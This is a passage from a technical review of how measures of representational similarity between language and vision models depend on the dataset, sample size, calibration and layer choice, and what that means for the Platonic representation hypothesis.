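A pool can also become denser because it contains several versions of the same item. Koepke and colleagues started with one generated caption per image and added more one at a time, up to 11. With *k* = 10, the image–text score fell from 0.110 to 0.008. CKA stayed between 0.47 and 0.50, and RSA between 0.37 and 0.40, so the models' broad arrangements matched as well as before.

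The score falls because of how mutual k-NN counts matches. In the language model, a caption's nearest neighbours are usually other captions of the same image. The vision model has only one image for all of these captions, and an image can't be its own neighbour, so its list contains other images. Once there are ten other captions of the same image, they can fill a caption's whole list of ten neighbours, so that none of them match.

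For two language models, extra captions could raise the score instead, because both models can place other captions of the same image nearest. Duplicated texts raise scores in the same way. Koepke and colleagues removed about a third of their 3.6 million Wikipedia pairs because the images or captions were duplicates, but in the examples they inspected, most of the matches that remained in the largest pools were near-duplicates that their filter had missed. Web pages that differ only in a date or a product name could also raise the score between two language models.

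Kutlu (2026), in *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations*, averaged the representations of several captions instead of adding each caption to the pool, and this raised agreement. He treats a caption as a noisy observation of a scene, because each writer mentions some details and leaves out others. Let *B* be the covariance of whatever the representations of all captions of a scene have in common, and *W* the average covariance of what is specific to one caption. Averaging *r* captions leaves *B* unchanged and divides *W* by *r*. If the image side has no such noise, then

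$$\text{CKA}_r=\text{CKA}^{*}\cdot\frac{\|B\|_F}{\|B+W/r\|_F}$$

where CKA\* is the score that the average of an unlimited number of captions would give. If *W* were half of *B*, a single caption would lower CKA by a third, and the average of five captions would lower it by only 9%.

Kutlu tested this on video clips with 20 captions each, extending the formula to allow for noise on the video side. Predictions from two captions per clip matched the CKA measured with averages of 6, 12 and 18 captions, with a mean error of at most 0.004. The correction also changed the ranking of models. With single captions, a 22-million-parameter sentence encoder agreed more with the vision model than any of the 7-billion-parameter language models, but after the correction it fell behind the Pythia models on the video clips.

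Kutlu compares two language models by giving them different captions of the same scene. This reduces the similarity that comes from shared wording, as using the English and German versions of the books does.

### Errors from small samples

As a sample grows, CKA and RSA approach fixed values, but mutual k-NN with a fixed *k* depends on increasingly fine distinctions between inputs. When Koepke and colleagues increased the number of photographs per class from 1 to 49, the image–text scores stayed stable for CKA and RSA but fell for mutual k-NN with a fixed *k*.

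In small samples, however, CKA is too high. Shi and colleagues give its expected value when the inputs of the two models are paired at random:

$$\frac{\sqrt{p_X\,p_Y}}{n-1}$$

Here $p_X$ and $p_Y$ are the effective numbers of directions in which the two sets of representations vary. If both are 50, the expected CKA is 0.31 on the 164 problems of HumanEval but only 0.024 on 2,048 texts. A CKA difference of 0.2 between a small benchmark and a large web sample could therefore come entirely from their difference in size.

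The excess arises because CKA's tables include the inner product of every text with itself, which is large in any model. Each table has *n* such entries out of *n*², so their share shrinks as the sample grows. Debiased CKA leaves out these entries and adjusts the rest of the formula. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026), a study of detecting whether one language model derives from another, debiasing largely removed the high CKA between unrelated random representations.

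The correction can also make scores too low. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) shows that a popular debiased estimator can give arbitrarily low scores to perfectly aligned representations if researchers record only some of the neurons. This matters more for brains than for open-weight language models, because researchers can record every coordinate of a model's representations.

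Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, prove that no estimator of CKA or of squared Procrustes distance is completely free of bias. They study a related measure, the squared distance between the two models' centred tables of inner products, which does have an unbiased estimator. For *M* inputs and $N_X$ and $N_Y$ sampled coordinates, the variance of this estimator is at most a constant times

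$$\text{CKD}^2\,\varepsilon+\varepsilon^2,\qquad \varepsilon=\frac1M+\frac1{N_X}+\frac1{N_Y}$$

where CKD² is the true squared distance. With 164 problems and 4,096 coordinates per model, 1/*M* is about 25 times as large as either of the other terms, so adding texts helps much more than adding coordinates. If the two representations clearly differ, halving the typical error takes about four times as many texts. The rate doesn't depend on how many dimensions the inputs have, so estimates on complex inputs improve just as quickly. The theorem assumes that researchers sample coordinates independently, which is only an approximation for a language model, and the experiments covered small networks and monkey brains.

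Repeated samples give a direct estimate of the error in mutual k-NN scores. Herbst and colleagues drew three samples of 1,024 pairs from each of two caption datasets and compared the image and text representations of models trained on both. The scores had standard deviations of 0.001 to 0.005. At this sample size, random error is small compared with most of the differences between datasets, although it may be larger for other models and texts.

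A common alternative is the bootstrap, which draws inputs from one sample with replacement. It can inflate mutual k-NN scores because it draws some texts twice, and each copy is then the other's nearest neighbour in both models. Kutlu avoids a similar problem with CKA by giving the inputs random weights instead of duplicating them.

### Comparing corpora of unequal size

These results give a rough estimate of how much size alone could affect scores on two of Wolfram and Schein's datasets, the 2,048 web texts and the 541 IFEval prompts. Suppose two models have a mutual k-NN score of 0.30 on the web texts with *k* = 10. On 541 texts of the same kind, their score would be about 0.304 if it changed with size as it does for the Pythia models, and about 0.40 if it changed as it does for pairs of vision models. A difference of 0.1 between scores on two datasets of these sizes might therefore be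 due entirely to size rather than content.

A smaller pool usually raises the score, so IFEval's small size may have hidden part of the difference between the two versions of Gemma-2-9B.

The simplest remedy is to draw several random samples of 541 web texts, keep *k* = 10, and compare their average score with the IFEval score. Another option is to set *k* to the same share of each dataset. Shi and colleagues found that at equal shares, scores with *k* = 10 and *k* = 100 differed by at most 4%, but scores with *k* = 1 differed by up to 19%. Matching *k* = 10 on 2,048 texts would require *k* = 2.6 on IFEval. This can be rounded to 3, but such small values make the comparison less exact.

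Equal numbers of texts don't guarantee equal density. In OpenLlama-3B, the average similarity between a text and its nearest neighbour was 0.93 for generated descriptions of 1,000 photographs, one from each class, but only 0.76 for a million Wikipedia captions. One model wrote all the descriptions from the same instructions, which may have made them unusually alike. A thousand film reviews are probably also closer together than a thousand web pages on mixed subjects. Using samples of equal size removes the effect of the number of texts, but not the difference in density that comes from the corpora themselves.

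## What dependence on the dataset means for claims that models converge

Similarity on one set of texts is a much narrower finding than the Platonic representation hypothesis, which covers every input that reflects the world and models that nobody has built yet. Getting from the finding to the hypothesis takes at least five claims:

1. Two models' representations are more similar than chance on a particular probe dataset.
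2. They would also be similar on other datasets about the world.
3. More capable models are more similar to each other than less capable ones.
4. The similarity arises because the models represent the same facts about the world, not because the texts share a format or the models share training documents.
5. The trend will continue until the representations are nearly the same.

A similarity score measured on web text is still correct for web text, even if the score on film reviews is very different. Dataset dependence mainly weakens the claim that the result extends to other datasets. It also weakens the claim about capability, because a trend can appear on one dataset and not on another. For example, the trend between language models and a vision model disappeared when Koepke and colleagues searched for ten neighbours among a million captions instead of 1,024. The claim about causes is also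 in doubt, since models can agree about a line inviting readers to follow someone on Twitter. The forecast relies on the trend, so doubts about the trend apply to it too.

### Why models might converge

Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence. First, models are trained on general tasks. Each task rules out some representations, so fewer representations suit a thousand tasks than ten, and predicting text from the whole internet amounts to a great many tasks. Second, if one representation is best for a training objective, a large network is more likely than a small one to have the capacity to come close to it. Third, neural networks tend to find simple representations among the many that could fit the same data, and Huh and colleagues suggest that this tendency grows with network size.

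They also prove convergence in an idealised world made of separate events. Each event has exactly one photograph and exactly one description, so neither loses any information. A contrastive learner, which trains by telling observations that occur close together in time from random pairs, then ends up with the inner products

$$\langle f(x_a),f(x_b)\rangle=\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}+c$$

Here $P(a,b)$ is the probability that events *a* and *b* occur close together, $P(a)$ and $P(b)$ are their separate probabilities, and *c* is the same for all pairs. If two events occur together four times as often as they would by chance, their inner product is log 4 (about 1.39) plus *c*. These probabilities are the same for photographs as for descriptions, so a vision model and a language model have the same inner products, apart from *c*.

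The constant cancels when one calculates distances or subtracts averages, so in this world the two models would have a CKA of 1 on any probe dataset. The measured similarity between real models depends on the dataset, which shows that they have not reached this end point, though they could still be getting closer to it.

Real observations lose information. A caption leaves out most of what a photograph shows, and no photograph conveys the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech", an example from Huh and colleagues. They expect the information that two kinds of input share to limit how similar their representations can become.

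The proof also depends on the training objective. Shi and colleagues analysed two contrastive learners that learn the same relation between inputs using different objectives. If *D* is a squared distance in the first learner, the corresponding one in the second approaches

$$2\left(1-e^{-D/(2t)}\right)$$

where *t* is a setting of the objective called the temperature. The formula compresses long distances but keeps their order. In simulations, the two learners ranked all the distances among eight inputs identically in 94 of 96 pairs of runs with about 17 billion training examples, but in none with 270 million or fewer. The distances themselves still differed with far more examples. In trained image networks, which do not meet the theorem's assumptions, the two objectives did not even lead to the same neighbours. This is less of a problem for comparisons among language models, most of which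 share the objective of predicting the next token.

### Which inputs the hypothesis covers

The Platonic representation hypothesis concerns models of reality, and random strings do not describe any part of reality. All three arguments for convergence rely on pressure from training, and hardly any training text looks like a hundred random characters. The hypothesis therefore predicts agreement on natural text, and disagreement on random strings is not a counterexample. Wolfram and Schein did find agreement on web pages, along with a shared progression through the layers that did not appear with random strings.

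This is a good defence, but the random strings still pose a problem. Early and late layers of different models did represent them similarly, apparently because of how the strings ended, so some of the similarity on web text may also arise without a model of reality.

The defence also doesn't explain differences among natural texts. Film reviews, novels and exam questions all concern the world or the people in it, so models that shared one model of reality should agree on all of them. The hypothesis can allow for low scores on vague or very short texts, because they contain little information. Huh and colleagues had a Llama 3 model summarise detailed image captions at several lengths, and found that the longer the caption, the more similar the language models' representations were to the vision models'.

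To keep the hypothesis testable, researchers would have to measure how informative the texts are before they see the similarity scores. Otherwise they could explain away any low score by calling the texts uninformative. Some known differences would be hard to explain by information content. In Usama and Chang's comparison, for example, similarity was higher on harder science questions but lower on harder arithmetic questions.

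### Calibration by shuffling

Larger models tend to have wider representations and more layers, and both can raise a similarity score by chance. Gröger and colleagues measure this effect by keeping the first model's representations in order and shuffling the second model's, so that text 1 in one model might be paired with text 507 in the other. This preserves the geometry of each model's representations but removes any real correspondence between the models.

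They repeat this 200 times, which gives 200 chance scores, and add the real score to the list. The 191st of these 201 scores, counting from the lowest, becomes the threshold $\tau$, which unrelated representations would exceed at most 5% of the time. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

Suppose a small language model has a CKA of 0.40 with a vision model and a threshold of 0.30, which gives a calibrated score of 0.14. A larger, wider model with a CKA of 0.55 and a threshold of 0.50 has a calibrated score of only 0.10. Similarity therefore appears to grow with model size in the raw scores but to shrink in the calibrated ones.

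Gröger and colleagues calibrate the highest score over all pairs of layers by applying the same shuffle to every layer of the second model and finding the highest score again. They use the shuffled scores to set the threshold.

Gröger and colleagues applied the calibration method to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using the 1,024 captioned Wikipedia images from the original study. Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for Procrustes distance fell from 0.89 to 0.39, but for mutual k-NN it stayed near 0.85. Further tests suggested that the models increasingly agreed on which inputs are neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours are. They therefore proposed the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, which holds that models converge on shared local neighbourhoods. They present it as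 a weaker form of the Platonic hypothesis, because models that agreed on all distances would also agree on neighbours.

Calibration removes the agreement that would arise if the texts were paired at random, but not the effect of choosing one set of texts over another. The linear model that outputs topic and tone and the one that outputs topic and formality had a CKA of 0.9 on the encyclopedia and 0.1 on the film reviews. Shuffling 1,000 texts would give an average CKA of about 0.002 on either dataset, so calibration would barely change either score. Agreement between models about how random strings end would also remain after calibration, because shuffling breaks that agreement and the baseline therefore doesn't include it.

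### Shared links and shared distances

Mutual k-NN and CKA differ in two ways. Mutual k-NN is local and depends only on which inputs are neighbours, whereas CKA covers the whole dataset and depends on the sizes of the similarities. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates these differences with a measure that covers the whole dataset but doesn't compare distances. It uses each model's minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the inputs with the smallest total length. With 1,024 inputs, each tree has 1,023 links, and the score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common.

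Like mutual k-NN, this score generally rose with model size on the same 1,024 Wikipedia images and captions, even after calibration. Across 204 pairs of models, the two measures had a rank correlation of 0.968.

You and colleagues then required the models to agree on distances as well. They gave each shared link or neighbour a weight that shrinks as the two models' distances diverge:

$$w=\exp\left(-\frac{|\log \tilde D_X-\log \tilde D_Y|}{\tau}\right)$$

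$\tilde D_X$ and $\tilde D_Y$ are the two distances after rescaling, and a smaller $\tau$ gives less weight to pairs whose distances disagree. If one distance is 10% longer than the other, the weight is 0.91 when $\tau$ is 1 and 0.39 when $\tau$ is 0.1. On average, mutual k-NN kept 86% of its original value when $\tau$ was 1 and 39% when $\tau$ was 0.1, while the tree measure kept 83% and 35%. Some decline is inevitable because the weights can only lower a score, so it is more informative that the trend with model size also flattened for both measures. You et al. conclude that models converge on which inputs are related, both locally and globally, but much less on distances.

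Shi and colleagues question the global half of this conclusion. A minimum spanning tree always includes the link between each input and its nearest neighbour, because otherwise replacing a longer link with that one would shorten the tree. In their comparison of vision and language models, about 88% of the links that two trees shared were nearest-neighbour links. The tree measure therefore mostly repeats mutual k-NN with *k* = 1. In nearly all pairs, the models also shared more of the other links than chance would predict, but Shi and colleagues found no clear increase with model size.

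### How the choice of layers can reverse a trend

Shi and colleagues also question whether calibration shows that global convergence is absent. Chance levels for CKA differ between layers because they depend on the number of directions in which a layer's representations vary. When researchers calibrate the highest score across all layers, the layers with the highest chance levels set the threshold, and these may not be the layers that produced the highest real score.

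Suppose the best-matching layers of a small and a large language model score 0.40 and 0.45 with a vision model, and the threshold for those layers alone is 0.05 in both cases. The calibrated scores are then 0.37 and 0.42, so the larger model is more similar to the vision model. Now suppose each language model also has a layer with a higher chance level, 0.10 in the small model and 0.30 in the large one. Calibrating the highest score over all layers raises the thresholds to about 0.10 and 0.30. The calibrated scores become 0.33 and 0.21, and the trend reverses although the representations haven't changed.

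Shi and colleagues tested this on four families of language models. The table shows the rank correlation between a language model's size and its highest CKA with a vision model, averaged over 17 vision models:

| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend persisted only in Pythia, the one family where the raw score grew faster than the chance level. When Shi and colleagues instead calibrated CKA at a fixed layer, either the middle or the last, the trend kept its direction in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

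The order of the two operations isn't the whole explanation. Shi and colleagues had predicted that the LLaMA-1 trend would keep its direction if they calibrated every pair of layers before taking the highest score, but it reversed, to −0.88. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA also had only three sizes each, too few for a statistically significant trend in either direction.

Mutual k-NN has the same chance level in every layer, and calibration changed its trends by at most 0.06. But preprocessing can change them much more. Huh and colleagues clip extreme values before scaling each vector to length 1. When Shi and colleagues skipped the clipping, the mutual k-NN trend for the middle layers of BLOOMZ went from 0.84 to −0.92, and the CKA trend from 0.70 to −1.00. A few very large activations can therefore determine whether larger models seem to converge, even when similarity is measured by shared nearest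 neighbours.

### Weak agreement that grows with size

Several studies found that models agree poorly about nearby inputs. Wu and Khosla's neighbourhood-weighted RSA was much lower for close sentences than for the whole dataset, and Huh and colleagues measured image–text scores no higher than 0.16. Yet Gröger and colleagues found the most robust growth in agreement about neighbours.

These results are compatible because the level of a score is separate from its trend with model size. Suppose that three language models of increasing size have mutual k-NN scores of 0.08, 0.11 and 0.14 with a vision model, and each has a calibrated CKA of 0.30 with it. Mutual k-NN rises with model size, but even the largest model shares only about one in seven neighbours with the vision model. CKA is higher for all three models but does not change with size.

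A low similarity score makes the forecast of full convergence less certain. If the invented models differ by a factor of two in size and the score keeps rising by 0.03 with each doubling, reaching 1 would take 29 more doublings, or a model about 500 million times as large. The trend might speed up, or it might level off at the limit that lossy captions impose.

The evidence for the trend also comes from few datasets. Gröger and colleagues, You and colleagues, and Shi and colleagues tested it mainly on the 1,024 Wikipedia images and captions that Huh and colleagues used. The first two groups found a similar pattern for video clips and their descriptions, so the trend is less likely to be peculiar to Wikipedia. But these studies compare language models with vision models, so they do not show that pairs of language models converge on film reviews or exam questions as the models grow, or that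 the trend would be equally steep on both. Stable rankings of model pairs across datasets would make that more likely, but the language studies so far found that the rankings changed considerably.

### Overlapping training data

Language models could also represent web text similarly because they trained on the same web text. Many developers use Wikipedia and parts of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation by training pairs of small models on datasets with a controlled overlap.

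For the language experiments, they divided a collection of text, either Shakespeare or simple children's stories, into 80 equal blocks. They trained two small GPT-style models on some of the blocks each and varied the share that both received from none to all. They trained image models on overlapping sets of photographs in the same way. CKA generally rose with the overlap, even on inputs unlike the training data, such as Wikipedia text for the language models. Shared training data may therefore still affect measured similarity when neither model has seen the probe texts, for example when the texts are articles published after both finished training.

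Li and colleagues separated the effect of shared data from that of shared tasks by training image classifiers on identical pictures of coloured shapes and digits and changing only the labels. In one pair, the first model learned to name the shape and the second to name the digit. In another, both learned to name shape, digit and colour together. CKA rose as the tasks became more alike, which supports the argument from task generality that Huh and colleagues had made without an experiment.

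Li and colleagues summarised the results using mutual information, which measures how much knowing the overlap reduces uncertainty about the similarity score. The mutual information was 0.360 for shared data, 0.566 for shared tasks and 0.747 when both increased together. A higher figure means that similarity follows overlap more closely, but not necessarily that overlap adds more similarity. The comparison is also uneven, because the figure for shared tasks comes only from the classifiers of shapes and digits, while the others combine several kinds of model.

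The experiments don't show how much of the agreement between large language models comes from shared documents. All the models were small, and the two models in each pair had the same architecture. Even when their training sets shared no blocks, both models were trained on text by the same author or on the same kind of story, so any remaining agreement could come from similar text as well as from the world the text describes.

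Doshi and colleagues trained models separately on two artificial languages with no symbols in common, and the models still represented translations similarly. This is evidence that models don't need shared documents for their representations to agree. Within a single bilingual model, the similarity appeared only once there was enough training data to learn the rules the languages share. Common structure behind the data can produce agreement. But the researchers built that structure into the languages, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the agreement on real web text comes from shared structure.

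### Mappings learned on one dataset and used on another

A stricter test of whether similarity extends beyond one dataset is to learn a map from one model's vectors to the other's on one kind of text, then check whether it works on another kind. With the linear models, for example, a map learned on a site where enthusiastic reviewers write casually could learn to predict formality from tone. It would then get formality backwards on a site where hostile reviewers are the casual ones.

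Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built such a translator for embedding models in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*. Their method, vec2vec, receives a million vectors from each of two models, with no texts shared between the two sets, and has to find the correspondence from the arrangement of the vectors alone.

The translator converts vectors from both models into a common space and from there into either model's space. During training, a second network learns to distinguish translated vectors from real ones, and the translator learns to produce vectors that the second network mistakes for real ones. A vector translated into the other model's space and back should match the original, and translation should preserve the inner products among vectors. When Jha and colleagues dropped the inner-product requirement for one pair of models, accuracy fell from 91% to zero. The method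 therefore relies on the two models arranging texts in similar ways.

The training texts were questions and answers from Wikipedia. To test a translation, the researchers checked how often the translated vector was closer to the second model's vector for the same text than to its vector for any other text. The last row averages the 14 translations between models that started from different pretrained networks:

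| Translation | Wikipedia questions and answers | Tweets | Medical records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite to GTR | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| Granite to GTE | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.08 |
| GTR to E5 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| GTE to Stella (same pretrained network) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Average for different pretrained networks | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.21 |

The result on the Wikipedia texts is strong evidence that these models share structure, because the translator had no matched examples to learn from. The translator also carried over well to tweets, although that test was easier because it had 800 candidates instead of 8,192. On medical records, with 8,192 candidates again, most translations between different pretrained networks failed to find the exact record.

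Jha and colleagues describe the translator as robust to very unfamiliar inputs, citing high cosine similarity between translated and correct vectors. For Granite to GTE, this was 0.87 on the Wikipedia texts and 0.85 on the medical records. But a cosine of 0.85 is weak evidence of robustness here, because a simpler method reached the same value on the Wikipedia texts while almost never finding the right text.

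The translations still kept part of the broad arrangement of the medical records, but lost most of the detail that separates one record from another. In translations from Granite to GTE, the correct record ranked 346th on average, within the nearest 5% of candidates. When the translated vectors were used to guess the ten most likely conditions for each patient, at least one guess was right for 36% of records, compared with 13% without translation and 100% with GTE's own vectors. Medical records are probably also more alike than answers from Wikipedia are, so the same translation error causes more mistakes.

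These results come from embedding models, most with 109 million to 278 million parameters, that are explicitly trained to place related texts close together. Large next-token predictors are not explicitly trained to do this, so a map between their hidden layers could transfer less well.
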